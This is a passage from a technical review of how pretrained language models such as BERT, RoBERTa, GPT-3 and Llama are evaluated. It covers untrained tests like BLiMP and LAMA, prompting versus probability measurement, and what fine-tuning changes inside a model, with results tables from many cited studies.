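CoLA, GLUE's own test of acceptability, shows why tests that need no training are attractive. It requires a yes-or-no judgment on each sentence, and there is no accepted way to get one from a model that only assigns probabilities, so researchers train a classifier on CoLA's labels. As Warstadt and colleagues point out, this makes it unclear whether the score reflects pretraining or fine-tuning. BLiMP tests much the same knowledge without any training labels.

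The randomly initialised LTG-BERT scored well above chance on MNLI but not on BLiMP, which supports their argument. If the scoring is sound, whatever a model scores above 50% on BLiMP must come from pretraining.

A higher probability for the grammatical sentence in a pair doesn't have to reflect knowledge of grammar, though. Probability also depends on a sentence's length and how common its words are, so the two sentences have to match in both. BLiMP has also been public since 2019, so its test items may be in a model's pretraining text even if the model has had no labelled training.

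### GPT-3 and the word-sense task

GPT-3's result on WiC is the standard example of an untrained test that seems to understate ability. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 solved examples in its prompt, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. BERT-large, which is roughly 500 times smaller, scored 69.6% after fine-tuning, and the best fine-tuned system reached 76.1%.

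GPT-3 could do some tasks well from a prompt. On COPA, the cause-and-effect task, it scored 92.0% with 32 examples, while fine-tuned BERT-large scored 70.6%. It also beat BERT-large on three of SuperGLUE's other seven tasks. OpenAI's researchers tried several other phrasings of WiC, and none worked well. They suspected that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two pieces of text, which would also fit its lower scores on the entailment tasks.

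Later models did better. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that scaling the same general kind of model to 540 billion parameters was enough to get above chance. PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, scored 64.6% according to *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022), still five points below fine-tuned BERT-large.

*WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) prompted six open models on new datasets of the same kind, because the original WiC may have leaked into training text. Llama 3 70B scored 75.1% on the dataset closest to WiC. That isn't strictly comparable with the 76.1% above, but the gap between prompting and fine-tuning has clearly narrowed. The models had also been trained to follow instructions after pretraining, so their scores don't measure pretraining alone.

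A larger model's success doesn't show that GPT-3 already had the ability. Better evidence would come from giving one model the same questions in an easier form, which Zhou and colleagues also did. WiC doesn't specify how different two uses of a word must be to count as different senses. When the prompt listed the possible senses, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 65.9% to 75.3% on pairs with clearly distinct senses. The list also gave the model information about the word, which may account for part of the gain.

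Without the list, the six models correctly identified 94.0% of the pairs with different senses but only 55.8% of those with the same sense. They separated senses more finely than the labels did. Human annotators reviewed 140 supposed errors on the set closest to WiC and judged the model right in 76. Fine-tuning on thousands of labelled pairs can teach a model how finely the dataset separates senses, so some of the advantage of fine-tuned models on WiC may come from familiarity with the labelling rather than a better grasp of word meanings.

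### How much depends on the wording

LAMA scores also depend on how the question is put. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *GPT Understands, Too*, tested BERT-base on facts about which country a place is in:

| Wording | Correct |
|---|---|
| [Place] is located in which country or state? ___ | 19.8% |
| [Place] is located in ___ | 31.3% |
| [Place] is located in which country? In ___ | 51.1% |

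BERT's weights are the same in all three rows, so a model that fails with one wording may still have stored the fact. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) therefore treats a LAMA score as a lower bound on what the model has stored. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) argues that, for prompting in general, failure in one setting is not reliable evidence that a model lacks a skill.

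Liu and colleagues then replaced the prompt's words with a few vectors and trained only those, keeping the model frozen. An 11-billion-parameter model's score on LAMA rose from 23.1% to 64.2%. BERT-base's score rose from 31.7% to 52.3%, about the same as the 51.6% it reached when they fine-tuned all its weights. They concluded that the models had stored far more facts than people had thought.

A few vectors can hardly hold thousands of separate facts, so much of the gain probably comes from the frozen model. But Liu and colleagues trained the vectors on facts from the same source as the test, with a similar mix of answers, so the vectors could have learned which countries or cities are common answers. Tuning a prompt on labelled data therefore brings back, on a smaller scale, the uncertainty that untrained tests were supposed to remove. The same team's SuperGLUE experiments don't show whether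 tuned prompts alone would fix the WiC result, because they also trained the model's weights.

Choosing among ordinary prompts can mislead in the other direction, by inflating the score. If a model guesses at random on 100 two-way questions and a researcher reports the best result from ten prompts, the expected score is about 58%, not 50%. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) proposes comparing such results with the best of several random guessers. In its experiments on a varied set of tasks, more than 20% of the results that beat ordinary chance failed to beat this stricter baseline. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 reached about 55% on the WiC development set but did no better than chance on the test set.

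### Asking about a sentence and measuring its probability

Prompting a model about grammar is a different test from comparing the probabilities of two sentences. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) illustrates the difference with the words "The keys to the cabinet". The direct method checks whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word. The prompting method puts the same words in a question about which word is most likely to come next. To answer well, the model has to understand the question and report its own prediction, as well as apply the rule of agreement.

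They compared the direct method with three kinds of prompt on six models, ranging from an 80-million-parameter Flan-T5 to versions of GPT-3.5. The tasks were:

- predicting the last word of a sentence
- choosing the more plausible ending, as in "The archer released the arrow" or "interview"
- judging whether a single sentence is good English
- choosing the better of two sentences

The direct method nearly always did best, with exceptions including the GPT-3.5 models on plausible endings. The answers correlated more weakly with the direct measurements as the task and prompt became less like plain next-word prediction. Models that did better than chance judged grammar more accurately when the prompt showed both sentences instead of one.

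A model that answers a question about grammar wrongly may still follow the rule when it predicts words. Hu and Levy tried only three kinds of prompt and included no solved examples, which might have helped the models. Most of the models had also been trained on more than next-word or missing-word prediction, so the experiment compares two ways of testing a model more than it isolates the effect of pretraining.

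The direct method needs the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI removed the option to look up the probability of any chosen word in one of its GPT-3.5 models.

### Competence and performance

Linguists describe this gap as one between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. For example, someone who loses track of a long sentence and gets a verb wrong still knows how agreement works. Noam Chomsky made the distinction central to linguistics in 1965.

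The linguist Roni Katzir denies that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. A person can often correct a mistake given more time, but a model computes the same probabilities from the same text every time. On this view, a model's wrong answer reflects a flaw in its competence.

Hu and Levy suggest that a model's competence is the information in the probabilities it assigns to plain sentences, and its performance is how it responds to prompts. They add that a model may correct its errors if the prompt includes examples or lets it write out its reasoning first. This seems a fair answer to Katzir's point about time, since each word of reasoning gives the model another round of computation.

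Their proposal is harder to defend as a complete account of competence. A sentence's probability depends on how common its words and topic are as well as on its grammar, and only comparing it with a matched sentence cancels out the effects of words and topic. The proposal is also of little use for tasks like MNLI that don't reduce to word prediction. For grammar, though, the distinction explains how the same weights can pass one test and fail another.

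### Why small models lose more

Developmental psychologists deal with a similar problem. A young child may fail a reasoning test because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call such extra difficulties task demands and test whether they harm weaker models more.

They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned. For word prediction and grammar, they compared measuring probabilities directly with prompting the model, as Hu and Levy had done. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared choosing between given answers with generating one. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the easier version, where the answers are given, a model only has to assign the coat's correct price, $1.50,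 a higher probability than the tempting $3.

Where answers were right or wrong, they measured the demand gap in log odds:

gap = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is accuracy on the easier version and p₂ is accuracy on the harder one. For example, accuracies of 80% and 60% give a gap of about 0.98.

The gap generally shrank as models grew. The effect was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for problems like the one about the coat, where larger models strongly favored the tempting answer. The Pythia models were an exception on several tasks. On grammar, they and the OLMo models stayed close to chance at every size when prompted. Hu and Frank also tracked one 7-billion-parameter model's performance on analogies and word prediction during training, and found that the less demanding tests revealed its abilities earlier.

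Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with word senses. They had each model pick the word's sense separately in each of the two sentences, then used software to compare the choices. With this method, Mistral 7B rose from 61.5% to 82.3%, while Llama 3 70B, already at 95.2%, fell slightly to 93.5%.

If the trend continues below a billion parameters, prompting would be especially unfair to encoders the size of BERT, which people still compare on GLUE. Fine-tuning has the advantage of removing much of the demand, because it teaches every model what the question is and how to answer it, but the same labels can also teach the model the answers. Minimal pairs avoid the demand without labels, but they can only test knowledge that two sentences can capture.

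### High scores for the wrong reasons

Tests that involve no training can also overstate what a model knows. Many LAMA questions give away their answers, because a person's name may suggest a nationality or birthplace. *K-Adapter* (2020) describes a filtered version of LAMA that leaves out questions that are easy to answer from names alone. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that on this version, BERT's score falls from 32.5% to 23.3% on one set of facts and from 11.4% to 5.7% on another. A model also learns from pretraining that a name sounds Italian, but that isn't the fact the question was meant to test.

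BLiMP scores can also be wrong because of a software fault. In *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM*, Păpușoi and Nisioi (2025) ran very simple systems through the BabyLM challenge's evaluation software, and one that used only word frequencies scored unexpectedly high. They traced the high score to a fault in the software, which could give full marks to a system that scored both sentences in a pair equally.

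"Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?" contain the same words, so any score that adds up word frequencies gives them the same total. If the software counts ties as correct, a system with no information about word order gets credit for knowing where words go. Real language models rarely give two different sentences exactly the same probability, so this fault probably made little difference to most of their scores. But it could have gone unnoticed for longer without such a simple baseline.

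### Is BLiMP evidence about how language is learned?

Researchers also use BLiMP to argue about human language. They argue that if a model learns English grammar from about as much text as a child hears, then that much text is enough to learn it. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) reply in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* that the argument works only if passing BLiMP requires knowing grammar.

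Many BLiMP items are structurally simple. Four of its six sets on subject-verb agreement put the subject right next to the verb. The other two put another noun in between, but the subject is always the first noun, so the rule "agree with the first noun" always works. Researchers wrote a simple rule of this kind for each of the 67 sets, based on word order or the presence of certain words. The rules averaged 84.35%, higher than GPT-2's 81.5%.

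The comparison favors the rules, because the people who wrote them knew what each set was testing, and GPT-2 was not given that information. The rules show that a system can score in the eighties without representing sentence structure, but not that GPT-2 does so, and Vázquez Martínez and colleagues don't claim it does. They also trained 5-gram models on speech to and around children. These models scored higher than BabyBERTa, a small neural model trained on the same material, on about a third of the BLiMP sets.

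As an alternative, they recommend sentences that linguists wrote for a journal and a textbook. The set covers 519 types of sentence, with eight examples of each, and many people have rated how acceptable they sound. On these sentences, a model that looks at only three words at a time did about as well as the BabyBERTa models, once its scores were corrected for sentence length and word frequency. The neural models' scores also varied more than human ratings across eight sentences with the same structure, by an average of 0.45 to 0.55 standard deviations compared with 0.29.

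They also object that a final score doesn't show the order in which a learner picks things up. Children learn to add "-ed" for the past tense by about the age of three, when they know around 300 verbs. One neural model of the past tense learned the rule from more than 3,000. A model could match an adult on every BLiMP pair and still have needed far more experience than a child to learn the basics.

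## What does fine-tuning change inside the model?

Researchers can also compare the same model before and after fine-tuning. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) sets out two hypotheses about what this comparison would show. Fine-tuning may mainly expose abilities the model gained in pretraining, or it may teach the model new ones.

If fine-tuning exposes abilities the model already has, then adjusting a few weights should be enough to score well, training on a small number of examples should produce most of the score, and probes should detect much the same linguistic information before and after. If fine-tuning adds abilities, then restricting which weights can change should lower scores, scores should keep rising with more labels, and probes should detect information they couldn't detect before. Fine-tuning could do both in one model, on different tasks or at different points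 in training on a single task.

### Which layers move

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, and on dependency parsing (finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on). They ran the same text through the original and fine-tuned models and picked 5,000 tokens at random. At each layer, they calculated how similar the tokens' vectors were to each other in each model, then correlated the original model's similarities with the fine-tuned model's. A correlation of 1 means that fine-tuning did not change the pattern of similarities between tokens.

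On Wikipedia sentences, the layers nearest the input hardly changed for any task. Fine-tuning on MNLI changed the model least, with a correlation of 0.84 even in the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply, while the parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. The MNLI and SQuAD models changed much more on text from their own task than on Wikipedia.

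The upper layers might change most only because the error signal starts at the head and weakens as it moves down. To see which changes mattered, Merchant and colleagues froze the lower layers during fine-tuning. MNLI accuracy dropped little until the freeze reached the last two layers. When they removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the rest, three layers were enough for accuracy comparable to the full model's. They conclude that most MNLI examples need only shallow processing, which fits the earlier evidence about shortcuts and shuffled words.

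The parsing result does not fit the exposing hypothesis well. Probes can extract a great deal of information about dependencies from a frozen BERT, so fine-tuning should expose this ability easily, yet parsing needed the deepest changes. Merchant and colleagues suggest that working out the whole dependency tree takes extra layers of processing.

Lee, Tang and Lin (2019), in *What Would Elsa Do?*, ran the freezing experiment on all the GLUE tasks except WNLI. The table shows some of their results for BERT-base. Scores are F1 for MRPC, correlations for CoLA and STS-B, and accuracies for the rest.

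| Task | No layers frozen | Lowest nine frozen | All twelve frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.2 | 82.0 | 56.4 |
| QNLI | 91.4 | 89.5 | 74.5 |
| STS-B | 88.8 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| CoLA | 58.3 | 47.5 | 29.4 |
| MRPC | 90.3 | 85.4 | 81.5 |
| RTE | 67.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that training a quarter of the layers is enough to reach 90% of the full score, except on CoLA. That standard is easier to meet on tasks where always giving the most common label already scores well. On RTE, training three layers scored 62.3, which is 92% of the 67.6 from training all of them. But always giving the most common label scores 53, and training three layers kept only 64% of the gain above that. On MRPC, where always answering "paraphrase" earns an F1 of 81.2, it kept less than half of the gain. Three layers also contain about 21 million weights, so training them is not a small adjustment.

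A completely frozen model can do badly for reasons that have little to do with what it learned in pretraining. RoBERTa-base scored 59.4 on CoLA with full fine-tuning, slightly more than BERT, but 0.0 with all its layers frozen. RoBERTa's pretraining has no task that uses the front marker to represent a whole sentence, so the vector passed to the head may not contain a usable summary until the model is fine-tuned.

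### Training a thousandth of the weights

Most steps in BERT multiply a vector x by a matrix W and then add a bias b:

output = W x + b

The bias shifts the output by the same amount for every input. Ben-Zaken and colleagues froze the matrices and trained only the biases and the head, a method they called BitFit. BERT-base has about 100,000 biases, or 0.09% of its weights. As a control, the researchers trained the same number of randomly chosen weights. The table lists GLUE tasks from the smallest training set to the largest.

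| Task | Training examples | Frozen | Random 0.09% | Biases only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 56.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 70.5 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 31.9 | 54.1 | 58.8 | 56.4 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 81.7 | 90.5 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 68.7 | 87.8 | 90.2 | 90.7 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 62.4 | 82.4 | 84.0 | 87.1 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 42.4 | 78.3 | 81.4 | 83.5 |

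Training only the biases gave slightly higher scores than full fine-tuning on the three smallest tasks, but scores two to three points lower on the two largest. Ben-Zaken and colleagues found the same pattern within one dataset when they trained on increasingly large subsets of SQuAD. They read their results as support for the exposing hypothesis. The gap on the largest tasks suggests that, with hundreds of thousands of labels, the model also learns something it can't learn by changing the biases alone. This could just as easily be a quirk of the dataset as a fact about English.

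Biases work better than other weights, but on MNLI the random control still recovered 87% of the difference between the frozen model and the fully trained one. On RTE it recovered only 44%.

### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how few numbers fine-tuning needs to adjust if each of them can affect the whole model. They wrote the fine-tuned weights as

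θ = θ₀ + P z

Here θ₀ is the full set of D pretrained weights, and z is a list of d numbers that all start at zero. P is a fixed random projection that turns any change in z into a change across all D weights. Training adjusts only z, so the weights can change in only d randomly chosen directions. The intrinsic dimension, d₉₀, is the smallest d at which training reaches 90% of the full fine-tuning score. For example, if full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%.

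The d₉₀ estimates for a small GLUE task and a large one come from a version of the method that also learns how strongly to change each layer and counts those per-layer strengths toward d.

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-large has 355 million weights, but adjusting 207 numbers, which fit in less than a kilobyte, is enough to reach 90% of the score it gets from full fine-tuning on MRPC.

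To see whether pretraining was responsible, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-base from scratch and measured d₉₀ every 10,000 steps on six datasets, including MRPC, QQP, SST-2 and MNLI. d₉₀ fell steadily during pretraining, although the model never saw those tasks. This is better evidence of pretraining's effect than a low d₉₀ for a finished model, because the architecture stayed the same while the amount of pretraining changed.

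However, the 90% target is also lenient. On MRPC, always choosing the most common label gives 68% accuracy. If the full score is 85%, the target is 76.5%, so a model has to make only half of the gain above 68%. On QQP, the RoBERTa-base that Sinha and colleagues pretrained normally scored 91.3, which would put the target at 82.2. The same architecture with no pretraining scored 81.5, just short of the target. It had to train all its weights to get there, though, so pretraining still made the task far easier to learn.

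A low intrinsic dimension could help explain why a few thousand examples are enough to tune hundreds of millions of weights. Aghajanyan and colleagues derive a bound of the form

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + O(√(d/m))

where m is the number of training examples. For RoBERTa-large on MRPC, √(207/3,700) is about 0.24. If d were all 355 million weights, the same expression would be about 310, which says nothing about an error rate that can't exceed 1. But the bound covers only models trained in the restricted way. Aghajanyan and colleagues note that nobody had yet shown that ordinary fine-tuning stays within so few dimensions.

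### Why a small weight change can still teach a lot

These experiments show that a small change is enough for most of the score. They don't show that the model learned little, because the number of trained weights is a poor measure of information. At the usual 32 bits each, 207 numbers take up 6,624 bits. That is enough, in principle, to store every label in MRPC's training set, since its 3,700 yes-or-no labels contain at most 3,700 bits. BERT-base's 100,000 biases can hold about 3.2 million bits, while MNLI's labels contain at most 623,000. Trained weights don't use all of that precision, but the counts alone can't rule out that the model absorbed all the information in the labels.

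A small change to the weights can also have a large effect on behaviour. A pretrained model already represents the word "not", so fine-tuning may need to change very few weights to connect it to the answer "contradiction". That rule is still new, since nothing in pretraining taught the model to answer that way. A small update therefore suggests that the model already had the representations it needed, but not that it had already connected them, or that fine-tuning connected them in the way the task was meant to test.

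Training only a few weights can also work without pretraining. Ben-Zaken and colleagues cite a study in which image-recognition networks with random weights reached reasonable accuracy after only the layers that rescale and shift their signals were trained. Random features can apparently be useful if training can select among them.

### Probe scores before and after fine-tuning

Merchant and colleagues also ran Tenney and colleagues' edge probes on BERT before and after fine-tuning. Scores fell on all eight probing tasks after fine-tuning on MNLI, but the largest drop was only 2.2 points, for types of phrase, and the drop for parts of speech was 0.2. A randomly initialised model scored between 6 and 41 points lower than the pretrained one. So the information that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected BERT still had when it failed HANS does seem to survive fine-tuning on MNLI. Fine-tuning on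 parsing raised the score for types of phrase by 4.4 points, which looks more like a gain in knowledge.

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, give reasons to doubt that a higher probe score means new knowledge. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller BERT variant whose layers all share the same weights) on CoLA, SST-2, RTE and SQuAD, then trained linear probes on each layer. In one probing task, bigram shift, the probe classifies whether two neighbouring words in a sentence have been swapped. The probe's input was either the vector at the front marker or the average of all the token vectors.

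The table shows the change in bigram-shift accuracy after fine-tuning, in points, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

| Model | CoLA, front marker | CoLA, average vector | SST-2, front marker | SST-2, average vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.7 | +1.5 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa | +5.4 | +1.7 | −7.2 | −4.9 |
| ALBERT | +3.4 | +0.7 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Fine-tuning on CoLA improved the front-marker scores on word order, as one would expect from a task about acceptable sentences. Most of the gain disappears when the probe uses the average vector, and even the improved front-marker scores were not significantly better than those from the average vector of the original model. Much of the information was already in the token vectors, and fine-tuning seems to have moved it to where the head could use it.

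The models' attention, which controls how much each token draws on the others, supports this explanation. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on CoLA in the usual way spread the front marker's attention more evenly over the sentence in the last three layers. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with a head that used the average vector instead, the attention changed much less.

The losses after SST-2 are harder to interpret. Judging a film review doesn't often depend on whether two neighbouring words are in the right order, so the model may have discarded that information or kept it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Mosbach and colleagues attached the original word-prediction layer to the fine-tuned models and found that perplexity rose, more so after SST-2 than after CoLA. Restoring the original last layers reversed most of that rise. But the word-prediction layer was fitted to the old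 vectors, so it could fail on the new ones even if they contained the same information. Mosbach and colleagues therefore warn against treating a change in probe accuracy, in either direction, as a change in linguistic knowledge.

### Larger datasets change the model more

Studies of this kind often compare tasks with very different amounts of data. In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) fine-tuned BERT-base on all of a task's examples and on smaller samples, to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the amount of data. Before fine-tuning, a linear probe on the last layer scored 83.2% on bigram shift. The table shows how many points the probe gained or lost after fine-tuning.

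| Fine-tuning task | All examples | 7,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | −29.1 | −5.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| MNLI | −19.5 | −8.8 | −6.4 | −3.1 |
| SST-2 | −5.8 | −4.9 | −3.4 | −3.2 |
| MRPC | −3.9 | n/a | −3.5 | −2.3 |
| CoLA | +6.2 | +6.1 | +5.6 | +4.9 |

After fine-tuning for five passes through all of QQP, the word-order probe scored 54.1%, barely better than guessing. Pretraining on shuffled text had hardly lowered QQP scores, so the task probably needs little word order, and the last layer stopped representing it in a form that a linear probe could read. Neither hypothesis about fine-tuning fully explains this result, because fine-tuning hid or removed information instead of exposing or adding it.

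The damage comes mainly from the number of weight updates. When Mehrafarin and colleagues gave the small samples as many updates as one pass through the full dataset, the probe scores came within three points of each other. After one pass through QQP, the bigram shift score was still 73.3%, so the other four passes caused much of the damage. Fine-tuning the QQP model further on a small task, MRPC, didn't repair it, and its probe score stayed close to that of a model trained on QQP alone.

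Differences in method may explain why these losses are larger than the changes Merchant and colleagues found after MNLI. Edge probes can draw on all the layers at once, including the lower ones that fine-tuning barely changes, while Mehrafarin and colleagues probed one layer at a time. Mehrafarin and colleagues also trained on MNLI for five passes instead of the standard three. Together, the studies suggest that the model as a whole keeps most of its linguistic information, while the last layer, which feeds the head, becomes specialised for the task.

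### Tiny updates in current models

Researchers now widely accept that fine-tuning needs only a small update. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) treats this as known and adds that rank-one adapters, which change each weight matrix by the product of one column and one row, match full fine-tuning in many settings.

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used a method close to BitFit in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They added a trained bias vector to each layer of four base models and left the original weights unchanged. On the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, these models matched and sometimes beat fully fine-tuned ones. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the reasoning skills.

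In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by training only 13 numbers (26 bytes). They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and training rewards the correct ones. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every word of a solution, relevant or not, while the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. GLUE labels are more like the reward in this respect, since each is a single short signal.

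The 15-point gain may not reflect newly exposed reasoning. The model had already been trained to follow instructions, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. In a second experiment, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, a baseline taken from other researchers' evaluation, and training 13 parameters added less than four points. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from learning to answer in the expected way. The average score on six mathematics tests, most of them harder than GSM8K, rose more, from 40.3 to 50.1, compared with 55.2 after full fine-tuning.

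Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, count bits instead of weights, which avoids the problem with comparing numbers of parameters. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program has to contain everything needed to adapt the model, whether that is a prompt, a compressed training set or a set of trained weights. Nobody can compute the minimum program length, so the researchers look for short programs that work, and their figures are upper bounds.

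A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without adaptation, none of the three pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6%. For the smaller Olmo3-7B, the best result from any program was 67.6% with pretrained weights and 1.1% with random ones, so the short programs rely on the pretrained weights to solve the problems.

Reaching a model's best score can take far more information than the first large gain, which often takes little. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits on GSM8K, and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed 6.2 gigabytes. Critics of the view that fine-tuning exposes existing knowledge had argued that, if it were true, a few examples should be enough to reach the best score, and they usually aren't. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that the hypothesis has to specify a level of performance. This seems right, and it makes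 whether fine-tuning exposes knowledge or adds it a question of degree.

### When more examples make a model worse

Further fine-tuning can harm a model's factual knowledge. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions the models had to answer from memory. They first measured how often each pretrained model completed each fact correctly across 21 wordings, and sorted the facts into five groups from unknown to well known. They then fine-tuned the models on questions from one group at a time.

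Performance generally peaked at 240 fine-tuning examples and often fell with more. Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on facts it hadn't known, scored about 9 points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240, and the largest drop in the study was about 14 points. Training on facts the model partly knew worked best. In one set of runs, the model trained on the best-known facts improved slightly with more data.

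The test questions covered different facts from the training questions. Learning where one person was born doesn't help a model answer where another was born, so fine-tuning had little chance to add the knowledge the test required. It could teach the model how to answer, which apparently takes a few hundred examples, and further training could mostly interfere with what the model knew. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning exposes stored facts and can damage access to them, but it doesn't test whether fine-tuning can teach new facts.

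Ye and colleagues also tried reversing the weight changes, starting with the largest. In Llama 3 8B trained on 1,920 unknown facts, resetting 20% of the weights undid 92% of the total change and raised accuracy from 45.0% to 54.8%. Resetting 60% undid 98.7% of the change and lowered accuracy to 1.5%. Most of the total change was harmful or useless, but some of the smallest adjustments seem to have been essential. The size of a weight change is evidently no better a guide to what a model learned than the number of weights that changed.

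GLUE doesn't follow this pattern, at least for BERT. BERT's accuracy on MNLI keeps rising well beyond 240 training examples, perhaps because the model has to learn where the dataset separates "neutral" from the other labels, which the training labels help it do.

### What this means for RTE and MNLI

With BERT's standard recipe, fine-tuning on RTE takes only about 230 updates, compared with 37,000 for MNLI. The RTE labels contain at most 2,500 bits of information. A model can also learn something from the sentences, but RTE has little text from which to learn English. Sinha and colleagues' RoBERTa with random weights scored 53.0 on RTE, no better than always giving the most common label. Training only BERT-base's biases worked as well on RTE as training all its parameters. So the part of BERT's RTE score above 53 depends almost entirely on pretraining.

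RTE scores are noisy because the development set has only about 278 examples. At 70% accuracy, the choice of examples alone gives a standard error of 2.7 points, so a difference of two or three points between two pretrained models is weak evidence that one of them learned more.

For the larger tasks, Mehrafarin and colleagues' results on smaller training samples show how the score rises with more training data. The shares below are fractions of the final gain, measured against chance for MNLI and against always predicting the most common label for QQP.

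| Labelled examples | MNLI | Share of gain | QQP | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.2 | 54% | 76.9 | 50% |
| 2,500 | 68.6 | 71% | 79.9 | 61% |
| 7,000 | 73.7 | 81% | 82.4 | 70% |
| All | 83.2 | 100% | 90.6 | 100% |

With 1,000 labels, pretrained BERT does about as well on MNLI as the randomly initialised BERT-base that Kovaleva and colleagues trained on all 393,000, which scored 61.0%. That baseline was probably undertrained, but the comparison still shows that a pretrained model can need far fewer labels. With 2,500 labels, about as many as RTE has, BERT gets 71% of the gain it gets from the full training set. Training on the other 390,000 examples adds the remaining 14.6 points. Some of that rise may come from extra updates, because Mehrafarin and colleagues made five passes through each sample, so larger samples also meant more updates.

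Those last 14.6 points could reflect better inference, familiarity with how crowdworkers labelled the pairs, or shortcuts that a model can learn only from a large dataset. Pretraining still affects how well a model uses the extra labels, so fine-tuning alone doesn't account for the gain. But if two models differ by a point on MNLI after full training, that difference may have arisen after the first 2,500 examples, and the models may have ranked differently at that point.

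## Do probes, untrained tests and fine-tuned scores rank models alike?

Researchers use GLUE scores, probes and minimal pairs as evidence of what a model learned in pretraining. If all three measured the same knowledge, they would rank models in much the same order, and the choice between them would hardly matter.

Rank correlation shows how similar two orders are. The most common version, Spearman's, is

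ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Small groups produce large values by chance. If two measures are unrelated, ρ has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five models and about 0.2 for 27.

### How much text each score needs

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared RoBERTa models that differ mainly in how much text they were pretrained on. Twelve came from an earlier project, three for each corpus size: 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. The thirteenth was the published RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words. Three models with random weights served as a baseline.

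The team ran edge probes, codelength, BLiMP and five SuperGLUE tasks on these models. Except on BLiMP, they rescaled each task's scores so that the worst model got 0 and the best got 1. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores against the logarithm of the number of words.

| Measure | What trains on labels | Where most of the gain comes | Beyond 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge probing, ten tasks | The probe | 90% of it below 20 million words | Nearly flat |
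| Codelength, same tasks | The probe | Below 100 million words | Little change |
| BLiMP | Nothing | Between 1 and 100 million words | About 6 more points |
| SuperGLUE, five tasks | The whole model | Fastest above 1 billion words on most tasks | Still rising at 30 billion |

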